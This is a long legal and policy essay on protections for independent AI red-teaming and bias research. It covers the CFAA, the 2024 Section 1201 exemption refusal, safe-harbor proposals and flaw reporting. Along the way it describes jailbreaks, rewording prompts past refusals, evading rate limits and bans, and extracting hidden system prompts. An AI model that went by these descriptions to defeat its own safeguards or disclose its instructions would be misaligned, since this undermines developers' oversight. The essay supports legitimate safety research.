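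People who favour liability can point to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form, for example to retrieve private records. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, notes that the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers this illegal. An article in Lawfare argues that manipulating an AI system can also be a cybercrime, though it accepts that some manipulation may be legitimate security research.

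The comparison with SQL injection fits some tests better than others. Researchers have found prompts that make a model repeat parts of its training data. That text already existed, and the company may have meant to keep it private, so it resembles a record in a closed database. An extremist leaflet did not exist until the model generated it, so it is hard to say which closed area it came from. The résumé researcher faces the least legal risk, because she asks a yes-or-no question and gets an answer in the ordinary way.

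Another part of the CFAA applies to anyone who knowingly sends a computer a "program, information, code, or command" and intentionally damages it. Courts define damage broadly. One appeals court found damage where a labour union had disrupted a company's systems by flooding it with calls and emails. But courts generally agree that obtaining information is not damage. A red-teamer would face more legal risk if her prompts slowed the service for other people or corrupted the answers they received than if they only obtained information.

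A company that sued would also have to show $5,000 in losses. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court indicated that these must be technological harms of the kind hacking causes, so bad publicity would probably not count. The red-teamer could also argue that a prompt in plain English is protected speech. The closest precedent is a 2008 dispute over a talk that MIT students planned to give about riding Boston's subway for free. The judge doubted that giving a talk could count as sending a "command" to a computer, but the case settled before he wrote an opinion.

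### The 2022 charging policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. It used the usual software-security definition of such research, which covers careful testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability".

That wording may leave out a test for bias, even if the researcher avoids harm and publishes her results to protect job applicants. It is less clear whether it covers tests for harmful output. A red-teamer who gets past a safety filter could argue that she found a vulnerability in the filter. That argument is harder to make if a model produces hateful text in reply to an ordinary question, because no barrier has failed.

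Another part of the policy may help bias researchers more. The Department listed conduct that does not warrant federal charges on its own, including creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is almost exactly the plan in *Sandvig*. The list also includes violating an access restriction contained in terms of service. That should cover someone who merely breaks an AI company's terms, whether or not her work counts as security research.

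The policy is only an instruction to federal prosecutors. Albert and colleagues point out that the Department could change it at any time. The 2022 announcement is now in the Department's web archive, under a notice that its contents may be outdated, but archiving it did not repeal the policy. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, and California has an anti-hacking law much like the CFAA. It also doesn't stop an AI company from suing. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* warns researchers that the revision doesn't affect civil liability under the CFAA.

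### Accusations and lawsuits so far

In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, citing more than 100 pages of examples of allegedly infringing output. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case and alleged that the Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that broke OpenAI's terms of use. OpenAI made this allegation to challenge the newspaper's evidence and did not bring a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

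In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein nevertheless relied partly on the examples when he refused to dismiss the claims that OpenAI had contributed to copyright infringement by its users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025). At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the decision doesn't settle whether the Times obtained the examples lawfully. No ruling on the hacking allegation appears to have followed.

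The Times was gathering evidence for its own lawsuit, so it was not a typical outside tester. But its method resembled that of Marcus and Southen, who prompted Midjourney until it reproduced images from films. If OpenAI were legally correct to call the Times's method hacking, much ordinary research on copying by AI models would be hacking too.

No AI developer appears to have sued a good-faith tester. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no developer had sued anyone to enforce its terms. But in 2026, xAI sued a user of its chatbot Grok, alleging that he breached its terms by writing prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards and generating child sexual abuse material. The suit is thought to be the first by an AI company against a user over its own system's output, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

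That allegation does not involve good-faith research, and such images are illegal whatever a contract says. But many red-teamers also write prompts to defeat safeguards, and a ruling that this breaches an enforceable contract could help a company sue them.

The lack of lawsuits against testers is somewhat reassuring, but court records don't capture every legal threat. Albert and colleagues cite an online archive of threats that companies have made against security researchers over several decades. A researcher who withdraws a paper after receiving a lawyer's letter leaves no court record. She may withdraw it even if she would probably win in court, because she would have to pay for a defence first.

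## The failed request for a copyright-law exemption

Under Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, someone who breaks a digital lock on a copyrighted computer program can be liable even if they copy nothing. In 2023 a petitioner asked the government to exempt research on bias in AI models. The government refused in October 2024, mainly because its copyright officials thought the researchers probably weren't breaking any locks.

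### What Section 1201 forbids

Congress feared that digital technology would let people make near-perfect copies of films, music and software on a vast scale, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). Copyright owners protect these works with digital locks (technological protection measures), such as the encryption on a DVD. Section 1201 makes it illegal to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. The copyright owner can sue, and some violations are crimes.

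Under Section 1201, to circumvent a technological measure means to descramble a scrambled work, decrypt an encrypted one, or otherwise "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access to a work if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply "information, or a process or a treatment", with the owner's authority, to gain access.

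DVD encryption illustrates both definitions. A licensed player uses a key to unscramble the film, so the encryption controls access, and someone who decrypts the disc without a licensed key circumvents it. A notice on the box forbidding public screenings does not control access, because the film plays whether or not the owner obeys. Much of the dispute about AI was over whether a chatbot's restrictions are more like the encryption or the notice.

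### How the government grants exemptions

Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the law, including narrow ones for security testing and encryption research, and set up a procedure for temporary ones. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular classes of works, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register must first consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions. In 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen, including the renewal of one for good-faith security research.

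An exemption removes liability only for breaking the lock. It doesn't excuse a breach of contract or a violation of the CFAA, and it doesn't let anyone distribute lock-breaking tools, which Section 1201 bans separately.

Petitioners for an exemption carry the burden of proof. They must show that the proposed class includes some copyrighted works and that their intended use of those works is probably lawful under copyright law. They must also show that the ban on breaking digital locks is what hinders them, and that the harm is already happening or likely within three years. Inconvenience or speculation is not enough. Petitioners must meet a "more likely than not" standard throughout, and the U.S. Copyright Office gives them no benefit of the doubt where the law is unclear.

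The causation requirement mattered most for AI. If a contract prevents the research, lifting the ban in Section 1201 would not help the researcher, because the contract would still apply.

### The petition, its supporters and its opponents

Jonathan Weiss filed the petition that became Proposed Class 4. He asked for permission to bypass digital locks on generative AI models solely to research their biases. His supporters widened the request to "trustworthiness research", which also covers harmful output and other non-security flaws.

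Supporters of the request included the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, and the companies HackerOne, OpenPolicy and Cranium AI. A group of researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford also backed it, several of whom had worked on the 2024 safe-harbor paper by Longpre and colleagues. An exemption for security research already existed, but they worried that it might not cover someone who tests a model for racial discrimination.

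The supporters thought three kinds of barrier used by AI companies might count as locks: account requirements, limits on how many questions a user may send in a given time, and safeguards that block some questions and answers. The supporters also said some researchers had avoided this work because they feared losing their accounts or being held liable.

The request also had support within the government. On 15 April 2024, the Justice Department's computer-crime and intellectual-property section wrote in support of independent AI red teaming. NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), the agency's formal advice to the Register, quotes the letter at length. The section argued that good-faith research into bias and harmful output could play a "similar, critical, role" to that of security research for computer networks. It recommended clarifying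 that the security exemption covers security research on AI, and asked the Copyright Office to consider how best to protect bias research too. Senator Mark Warner also strongly supported AI research beyond security in a letter on 24 May.

Three sets of opponents filed comments, and no AI developer was named among them. ACT | The App Association, a trade group for app developers, thought the request had no clear limits and could damage "all software markets". DVD CCA and AACS LA, which license the encryption on discs, pointed out that manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and Blu-ray players, and feared that an exemption for AI systems would let people break the encryption on films. The third set, the Joint Creators, consisted of trade groups for video games, films, news publishing and recorded music.

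The opponents' best argument was that nobody had identified the digital locks that researchers would need to bypass. The disc-encryption bodies noted that the researchers talked about password-protected accounts but did not propose to break any passwords. Steven Englund, who spoke for the Joint Creators at a hearing in April 2024, argued that the Copyright Office could not help if fear of breaking a company's terms was stopping projects, because it has no power over contracts.

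To get the exemption, supporters had to argue that their own methods probably counted as circumvention, which no researcher would want to tell a court. NTIA had noticed in an earlier round that neither side in these proceedings has much reason to ask whether a given barrier is legally a lock. The Hacking Policy Council therefore also asked the Copyright Office to say so clearly if it thought the barriers were not locks.

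### The Register narrows the request

Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, sent her recommendation to the Librarian of Congress on 18 October 2024. She described the research as valuable but recommended refusing the exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office stressed that refusing an exemption is not a judgment on whether an activity is worthwhile.

Perlmutter first narrowed the request to what the evidence covered. The supporters wanted to include computer programs on any machine "on which an AI system operates", which could extend to programs unrelated to the AI. She limited the class to programs that form part of a generative AI system. The supporters had argued that other kinds of AI are also biased, but they gave no specific example of Section 1201 obstructing research on them.

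She also limited the class to hosted systems, because nearly all the evidence concerned services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. The supporters cited research on downloadable models, where testers have no account to lose, but none of that research had been hindered.

The supporters' proposed wording also had a flaw. It protected research on a computer system only if the researcher had lawfully acquired the machine or had authorisation from the system's owner or operator. The operator of a hosted model is usually the AI company, so the exemption would have protected people who already had the company's permission. NTIA proposed deleting the authorisation requirement. Perlmutter analysed research done without permission because that was what the supporters had described.

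The Register of Copyrights accepted "trustworthiness" as a single purpose, despite opponents' complaint that the term could mean almost anything. One study in the evidence tested models against thirteen kinds of forbidden content, from malware to health advice, using nearly the same methods for each.

### Probably fair, but not blocked by Section 1201

Perlmutter thought that copyright probably protected at least some of the programs that make up an AI service, but she was less sure which of them a tester reaches. She left open whether copyright protects a model itself, which remains unsettled, and whether the user of a hosted system ever gains access to the model, since other programs pass messages between the user and the model.

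Perlmutter had less difficulty with fair use, the rule that allows some use of copyrighted works without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user takes, and the effect on the market for it. The supporters argued that the research produced new information about the programs, that the programs were functional rather than artistic, that the research involved little or no copying, and that fixing flaws would make an AI system more valuable. Perlmutter doubted that the research infringed anything, but agreed that if it did, all four factors favoured the researchers.

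The supporters had therefore met the part of the test that usually occupies copyright lawyers, but they failed on causation. They had described suspended accounts, caps on use, undocumented changes to models during experiments, and companies that would not disclose which model a product used. Perlmutter attributed all of these to the companies' control over their own servers. She even cited the safe-harbor paper against the request, since Longpre and colleagues had written in it that a legal safe harbor would not stop a company from suspending accounts.

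This part of Perlmutter's reasoning shows that an exemption would not have been enough, but Section 1201 could still add to the problem, because a researcher can fear both a ban and a lawsuit. NTIA made this argument by citing a 2021 precedent, in which the Register accepted that Section 1201 could harm security researchers even when other laws also applied to them, partly because its penalties can be much heavier. Similarly, the penalty for breaching a user agreement might be small compared with the penalty from a copyright claim. Perlmutter's stronger argument was that such a claim would probably fail.

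### Logins, rate limits and safeguards

A password check is a classic lock under Section 1201, because a user needs information to get in. Someone who hacked the login system could break the law. But the researchers had described signing in with valid passwords and then breaking the rules, or opening new accounts after a ban. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a line of federal trial-court decisions on the use of valid passwords, starting with a 2004 case in New York. The court in that case held that a defendant who allegedly entered a service with a password the service had issued did not bypass the password check in its "gatekeeping capacity". Most trial courts have agreed that using a valid password without permission is not circumvention. Perlmutter applied the same reasoning to new accounts, but added that she was not approving of the practice.

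A rate limit stops a user who sends too many requests in a short time. Perlmutter gave two reasons why Section 1201 does not cover how researchers deal with these limits. First, a rate limit does not require the user to supply anything like a key, only to stop sending requests for a while. Second, a script that waits longer after each error message complies with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation recommends this approach. The supporters also mentioned spreading requests over several internet addresses. Perlmutter responded by citing a 2016 Indiana case in which a website had blocked traffic from some internet providers but remained open through others. The court found that this did not effectively control access.

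Model safeguards were the hardest category. Perlmutter divided them into filters that check questions and answers, hidden instructions the company adds to each conversation, and training that makes a model less likely to produce harmful text. She concluded that none of them works like a lock, because a user needs no key to get an answer and an almost infinite variety of questions will pass the filters.

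The safeguards also have no clear boundary. In one study cited to her, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to get around them. In another test, Nvidia's filtering software blocked 97–99% of harmful requests, but also 2–5% of helpful ones. These figures support her point that a safeguard classifies each question, sometimes wrongly, and does not check whether the user has a key. They don't settle the legal question, because the encryption on a DVD still counts as a lock even if many people can break it.

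Perlmutter also thought, at least on the evidence before her, that a tester would not be circumventing the safeguards even if they did count as locks. A jailbreak is a prompt, and nothing she saw indicated that the system processes it differently from any other prompt. It may defeat the purpose of a safeguard without disabling or bypassing the technology itself. If the company then closes the account, it does so based on its reading of its terms of service. She took a similar view of fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on their own data. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, but it sometimes does so by accident, which makes the safeguards look even less like locks.

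Her conclusion is persuasive for a test that produces an extremist leaflet, because the safeguard isn't guarding any existing copyrighted work.

### Weighing the evidence of harm

The supporters' most concrete evidence came from *MasterKey*, a study by Gelei Deng and colleagues of how well jailbreaks work on popular chatbots. The team left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main experiment because it was designed for Chinese rather than English, and because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions that made extensive testing infeasible. The team instead ran a smaller experiment on Ernie in several languages, limited by the rate limit and the risk of further suspensions.

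Perlmutter accepted this as some evidence that account rules and rate limits hinder research. But the team hadn't written that it would have bypassed these restrictions if Section 1201 had allowed it, or that fear of any law had held it back. It had also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble. An exemption from an American copyright rule would not have stopped Baidu from suspending the accounts.

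She treated Reid Southen's Midjourney bans in much the same way, noting that he had finished his project and that Midjourney had not threatened him with a Section 1201 claim.

The supporters also argued that the law had a chilling effect, and cited the safe-harbor paper. The U.S. Copyright Office found no specific example in it of a project dropped because of Section 1201. The paper mentioned that security researchers had once needed an exemption, but their work was different. It also mentioned OpenAI's accusation that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT, which had no clear connection to Section 1201, and Weiss's petition, which could not serve as evidence for itself.

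This standard is hard to meet because abandoned projects leave little trace. Perlmutter accepted that supporters of an exemption don't always need to produce a threatening letter, but she wanted more evidence here because she doubted that the threat was real. She found the academics' statements too vague. NTIA gave more weight to those statements and to an open letter signed by more than 350 researchers, and concluded that Section 1201 contributed meaningfully to the chilling effect.

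Both officials could be right about the facts. Researchers may well have feared Section 1201, and the fear may have been mistaken. If so, the remedy is to tell them clearly that the law does not apply. In discussing the last factor the Register has to consider, Perlmutter made the related point that granting the exemption without better evidence could imply that anyone outside it, such as someone testing an AI system for a purpose it didn't mention, was breaking the law, when they probably weren't.

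The Librarian's final rule, issued on 28 October 2024, adopted no exemption for AI research. The U.S. Copyright Office refers readers to the Register's recommendation for the full reasoning.

### NTIA's dissent on the hidden prompt

NTIA agreed with most of Perlmutter's legal analysis, although it supported the exemption. It too concluded that breaking the terms of service, opening a new account after a ban and getting around a rate limit are not circumvention. It warned that otherwise anyone who opened a second account after any online service suspended their first could be liable under Section 1201, and ordinary disputes between websites and their users might become criminal matters.

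The disagreement concerned jailbreaks that make a chatbot reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. Copyright could protect these instructions because somebody wrote them, and the developer may train the chatbot not to reveal them. NTIA reasoned that this safeguard can control access to a copyrighted work, so a researcher who words a request to make the chatbot reveal the instructions would be circumventing an access control. NTIA did not think every jailbreak falls under Section 1201, but it thought some probably do, and that this was enough to justify an exemption.

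Unlike an extremist leaflet that a model writes on request, a system prompt exists before the tester asks for it, and the safeguard is meant to keep her from reading it. NTIA's reasoning could also apply to songs or articles that a model has memorised from its training data, if the company has trained the model not to repeat them.

But under the definition, a lock requires a key or process that people apply with the owner's authority to reach the work. A chatbot that is supposed never to reveal its instructions has no authorised way for a user to see them, so a court might conclude that hiding them does not count as a lock. Perlmutter replied briefly that jailbreaking, as the evidence described it, was unlikely to be circumvention, repeating her earlier view. She did not analyse the hidden prompt separately.

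She was also uneasy about how broad an exemption NTIA wanted. Earlier exemptions had mostly covered works and devices that people had lawfully acquired, while this one would have applied to servers belonging to someone else. Before recommending it, she would have had to consider the risk of abuse, the cost of the computing that testers would use, and whether companies could still offer free or cheap services.

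### A bias test under the two definitions

Suppose the résumé researcher tests a chatbot through her own account. The password check is an access control, but signing in with her password does not circumvent it, because she supplies the information it requires. Her script sends résumés until it reaches the rate limit, then pauses. The rate limit is not an access control, and she complies with it anyway by pausing.

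Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot whether to interview each applicant, and it answers yes or no. If it declines to judge people by their résumés, she rewords the question until it agrees. Under Perlmutter's reasoning, the refusal is not an access control, and the new wording is just another prompt. A company that wanted to sue would also have to name the copyrighted work she had reached, and a "yes" or "no" about an applicant is unlikely to qualify. Even if the company closed her account and she opened another with a valid password, the Section 1201 analysis would probably be the same.

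Suppose she finds a gap between Black and white applicants and suspects that the system prompt causes it, perhaps because the company told the chatbot to correct for discrimination and it overcorrects. The obvious way to check is to get the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. NTIA thinks this could be circumvention, but Perlmutter thinks it probably isn't. So while the law is fairly clear for a researcher who only measures a bias, it is less clear for one who also tries to find the cause.

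### Was the refusal a partial win?

The supporters did not get the exemption, but they got much of what the Hacking Policy Council had asked for in its second request. Perlmutter, the country's chief copyright official, considered accounts, rate limits and safeguards separately, and found in each case that Section 1201 did not inhibit the research the supporters had described. A tester accused of circumvention can now cite those findings in their defence, and can also cite NTIA on accounts and rate limits.

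This can reasonably be called a partial win because the supporters won an argument, but they did not get the legal protection of an exemption. An exemption is a regulation, so a researcher who met its conditions could rely on it against a circumvention claim even if the judge thought she had bypassed an access control. Perlmutter's findings would help her only if the judge agreed with them.

Courts would not have to follow the Register's recommendation, which only advised the Librarian on whether to grant an exemption. They interpret the statute for themselves, though they may find her reasoning persuasive. Perlmutter also worded her findings cautiously, saying the research was "unlikely" to fall under Section 1201, and she based that view on what she repeatedly described as a thin record. A company could bring better evidence to court, perhaps about a safeguard it had built to protect one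 particular file. The decisions she relied on came from trial courts, which do not bind one another. She described their view as the position of most such courts, so a company could look for one that had ruled the other way.

Her findings also cover only hosted generative systems. A company might store an AI model in encrypted form inside a phone or a television, and a tester who decrypted it would be much closer to someone who decrypts a DVD. Perlmutter did not consider that case because the supporters had given her no evidence about it. She also did not consider hiring software that ranks applicants without generating text.

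The exemption for security research might protect some of these testers. NTIA suggested that Register Perlmutter could extend it without a new exemption by interpreting "security flaw or vulnerability" to include at least some biased or harmful output. She declined because nobody had requested that expansion through the required procedure, and she was not convinced that the evidence would have justified it. She also noted that the exemption applies only to lawfully acquired devices or to systems whose operators have given permission, so it would rarely help people who test hosted models without permission. A researcher who has to circumvent an actual access control to test for bias therefore still cannot be sure that any exemption covers her.

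No copyright exemption could have filled the largest gaps in protection for testers. A company can still close a tester's account or bring a contract claim against her, and she still risks liability under the CFAA if she opens a new account after a ban. Perlmutter suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to help.

### The 2027 rulemaking

Supporters can try again every three years, and the next round has begun. Petitions for the tenth rulemaking were due on 24 August 2026. On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office issued a notice that grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters must send their evidence by 7 December 2026, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March 2027.

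The Copyright Office's overview of the proceeding gives a subject only for Class 8, which concerns repair, so it doesn't establish whether any of the ten classes covers AI research.

The existing exemption for good-faith security research should continue. It is listed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition and will go through the full procedure. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

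A new request for an AI exemption will need evidence that was missing in 2024. The most useful evidence would be testimony from a researcher who gave up a project because of Section 1201 and can name the project, the access control she would have had to bypass, and the copyrighted work it protected. An account suspension would not qualify, even if it was unfair. A project that depended on reading a hidden system prompt might qualify, since two government agencies have disagreed about whether reading one is legal.

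## What researchers have asked developers to promise

In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" in their systems. Almost a year later, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre complained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that few had kept the pledge. By then, researchers had asked the companies to promise not to sue people who test AI systems in good faith and not to close their accounts.

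### The 2024 paper and open letter

Twenty-three authors made these requests on 5 March 2024 in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which also surveyed seven companies' policies. The lead authors were Shayne Longpre of MIT, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Kevin Klyman of Stanford. Their co-authors included Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had banned, and Peter Henderson, who later wrote with Mark Lemley about whether AI companies can enforce their terms.

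The team released an open letter with the paper. More than 100 people had signed it by 7 March, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), and the total later passed 350. The signatories included Julia Angwin, a Pulitzer-winning journalist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They complained to companies including OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and Midjourney that their terms "offer no exemption for independent good faith research".

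A company can make such a promise without a new law. In *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues also hoped voluntary policies would lead to deeper change, because companies that receive reports of harmful flaws could learn how to act on them.

Three months earlier, in December 2023, the Hacking Policy Council had made a related request to governments. The council, whose founding members included Google, Intel, HackerOne and Bugcrowd according to SiliconANGLE (2023), asked them to "clarify and extend legal protections for independent AI red teaming" in a statement that Longpre and colleagues quote. It also wanted reports of AI misalignment to eventually follow two customs from software security, under which researchers give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it and the company does not retaliate.

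The signatories of the open letter asked companies to "indemnify" good-faith research. In law, to indemnify someone usually means to cover their losses, so a company might have to pay a tester's costs if someone else sued her. The promises that Longpre and colleagues drafted in detail do not go that far. The abstract of the March paper also used "indemnifying", but by July Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) had changed it to "protecting" in *Position*, the version published at a machine-learning conference.

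### The legal safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues wrote model wording for a company to add to its vulnerability disclosure policy. In it, the company promises not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against anyone who does good-faith research and follows the policy. The word "threaten" is useful because a lawyer's letter can stop a project even without a lawsuit.

The company then gives up the main claims it could use against a tester:

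- It will not claim under the DMCA that she circumvented a technological protection measure.
- It considers her research authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws.
- It waives any rule in its terms of service or usage policy that would forbid the research, but only for the purposes of that research.

If somebody else sues the tester, the company will also make it known that she acted in good faith. It can do little more, because it cannot give up other people's rights. If Midjourney had made this promise, a film studio could still have sued Southen over the images he obtained.

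The promise covers research into any behaviour of the system, including outputs that the usage policy prohibits, so it protects both the résumé researcher and the red-teamer who obtains extremist leaflets. However, the sentence about the CFAA authorises "your security research", which could exclude a test for bias. A company that adopted the wording would do better to delete "security".

In return, the tester accepts the usual conditions of a software-security safe harbor. If she comes across other people's private data, she stops, reports it immediately and deletes her copies. She reports flaws promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would break the law.

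Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that a company also give up sole authority to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to run a test without knowing how the company will judge it, and the company makes its judgment after seeing whether the results are embarrassing.

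Without that clause, a tester who was sued could ask a court to decide whether she had followed the policy. The company could still weaken the promise through the policy's other terms, such as by covering only a few systems or requiring a long delay before publication, but the tester could read those limits before she started.

### Why a company cannot waive criminal law

A company can give up its right to sue, but the government decides whether to prosecute. Some tests are crimes even if the company approves of them. In some places, it is illegal to knowingly prompt a model for certain content, even for red teaming, and the risk is greatest with systems that generate images or video.

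The company's promise may still help a tester accused of a crime under the CFAA, because its written authorisation of the research removes much of the basis for a charge. The promise would not help someone who generated illegal images of children.

Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, their own safe harbors for testing whether models produce illegal content. They think that guaranteed protection may need a statute, but that prosecutors could also issue a policy, as the Justice Department did for security research in 2022. HackerOne (2024) asked the department to extend that policy to good-faith red teaming for harms other than security flaws.

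### Conduct or credentials

To protect researchers, a company or court needs a way to tell who qualifies. It could look at who they are, for example by requiring a university post, or at what they did. Alex Abdo and four co-authors argued for looking at what researchers did in *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, a 2022 Knight Institute paper about social media.

The institute had first asked for a voluntary promise. In 2018 it asked Facebook to let researchers collect data automatically and create research accounts for investigations that served the public and respected users' privacy. Facebook considered the request for months before refusing, saying it could not distinguish good-faith from bad-faith uses of these tools. Abdo and colleagues replied that the law already draws such distinctions. American health-privacy law, for example, allows medical research on sensitive records, mostly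 with patients' consent.

They then drafted a bill that would protect people from lawsuits and prosecution. It covers automated data collection, data donated by users, and research accounts. The project must aim to inform the public about matters of public concern, and the researcher may use the data only for that purpose. The researcher must also take reasonable steps to protect users' privacy and must not materially burden the platform's operation.

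Anyone who meets these conditions qualifies. Abdo and colleagues don't require credentials because people without them do a great deal of useful research and journalism. They also argue that "researcher" and "journalist" are hard to define, and that a platform or government with the power to define them could exclude its critics. They add that a narrow legal definition might conflict with the First Amendment.

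Under the bill, a researcher decides for herself whether her project qualifies, and if a platform sues her, she has to show a court that it did. A project that looked honest at the start but turned out to be malicious would get no protection. But an honest researcher might not be sure she was protected until a judge agreed, and she would have to pay for her defence in the meantime. Abdo and colleagues observe that few researchers can afford to risk a court case against a large company.

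Longpre and colleagues adopted the same principle for their legal safe harbor. This matters because a rule that protected only academics would have excluded Southen, a film artist. But he might have failed the conduct test too, because he published within weeks of starting his tests, before the usual 90 days of confidentiality would have ended. To qualify, he would have had to report the copying to Midjourney and either wait or agree on a shorter period with the company.

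The Knight bill also lets platforms build technical barriers against researchers, although it protects researchers who get past them. It does not protect researchers' accounts, so it would not have stopped Facebook from disabling the NYU researchers' accounts.

### The technical safe harbor

One argument for protecting researchers' accounts is that bans deter researchers more than malicious users. A malicious user can work through disposable accounts under false names, while a university researcher generally uses her own name and may need the same account for the rest of her work. In its post announcing the letter, the Knight First Amendment Institute warns that if companies ban both, researchers will avoid studying the weaknesses that malicious users exploit.

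Longpre and colleagues worded this promise more cautiously than the legal one. The company "will" refrain from suing, but it only makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. It also promises not to restrict research because the results may be against its interests. Finally, it promises to review research proposals independently and promptly, provide a transparent appeals process, and restore accounts it has wrongly penalised.

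The wording is softer because a company may have to decide within minutes whether to close an account that is producing extremist leaflets, while a court has time to examine a researcher's conduct. Longpre and colleagues propose two ways to give companies the information they need to decide.

#### Approval by a university or nonprofit

Under the first design, the company lets trusted outside organisations decide who may test its models:

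1. The company agrees on a network of partners, such as universities and nonprofits. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that shares computing and other resources with researchers, should help choose them.
2. A researcher applies to one of the partners, which reviews her plans and decides whether to approve them.
3. She tests the model through an API key, a code that identifies the customer, issued to that partner.
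4. If somebody misuses the model, the company can trace the activity to the key, and the partner is responsible.

The University of Michigan set a precedent in social media by acting as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Social Science One, a partnership meant to give approved researchers access to Facebook data, is a less encouraging precedent. According to the Knight Institute, the first data took almost two years to arrive, and Facebook later admitted that the data set contained major errors. AI testers would be less exposed to such problems because they would generate their own data by questioning the model.

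The company would still choose its partners. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the design could fail if a company picked very few partners or left out its critics. The partners might also be too cautious. A university that must answer for every misuse of its key has good reason to reject the red-teamer with the leaflets and approve the résumé researcher, whose questions are harmless.

#### Registration and an independent appeal

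Under the second design, the company keeps control of accounts but has to take account of what researchers told it in advance:

1. The researcher registers before she starts. She gives her name, API key, affiliation, co-investigators and timetable, and says which forbidden topics she intends to test.
2. She reports any flaws through the same platform, so that the company can connect them to her registration.
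3. If a filter flags her account, the company looks for a registration. It may suspend an account that has none.
4. If she has registered, the company checks whether she belongs to a recognised research institution, whether the flagged prompts match her plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules.
5. If it still has concerns, it may suspend the account, but it must give its reasons to her institution or supervisor.
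6. She can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who applies published criteria within a fixed period, such as 30 days.

If the researcher with the leaflets had registered her study, a moderator could check her forty attempts to obtain extremist propaganda against a plan, dated a month earlier, to test how well the model resists such requests. She would also have a stronger appeal, because she could show that she had followed her plan and would not have to argue that she never tried to get round the safeguards.

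A 30-day appeal could still ruin an experiment, particularly if the company changed the model meanwhile. Both designs also identify researchers by their API keys, so they might not have helped Gorijavolu and colleagues, who needed to test health chatbots in the browser because the API might have given different answers. A company could fix this by letting researchers register ordinary accounts as well.

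More seriously, the fourth step brings back the credential requirement that Abdo and colleagues wanted to avoid. Southen co-wrote the paper with Longpre, but as an independent artist he would not have met its affiliation requirement. Longpre and colleagues would accept some nonprofits as research institutions, so he might have found one to vouch for him. Even so, their technical promise would mainly cover people backed by an institution, although their legal promise would cover anyone who behaved properly.

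### The 2025 plan for reporting flaws

A researcher who is free to test a model still has to get her findings to the people who can fix it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors, addresses this problem. Longpre, the lead author, described the situation as "a little bit of the Wild West", according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Some researchers never reported the flaws they found, and others told only one developer, even though a jailbreak that works on one model often works on competing models.

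Longpre and Appel summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Its first part is a standard report in which the tester identifies the system, gives the times of the tests, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policies it violates. If the flaw is in the model's output, the tester should also state how often the bad output appears. This requirement suits bias research especially well, because a difference in acceptance rates across thousands of matched résumés might prove that a hiring model is biased, which a single rejection cannot.

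The second part is model legal language in which developers would agree not to take legal action if there was "no evidence" that a researcher had broken their rules for testing. This is more generous to researchers than the Knight bill, which requires them to prove that they met its conditions, because a company would need some evidence against a researcher before it could sue.

Third, developers would offer flaw bounties, which resemble the bug bounties of software security but also reward people who find safety problems such as bias or dangerous advice. Longpre and Appel want each developer to run a reporting system that accepts anonymous reports and lets the researcher discuss a fix, whereas many companies had only an email address for reports.

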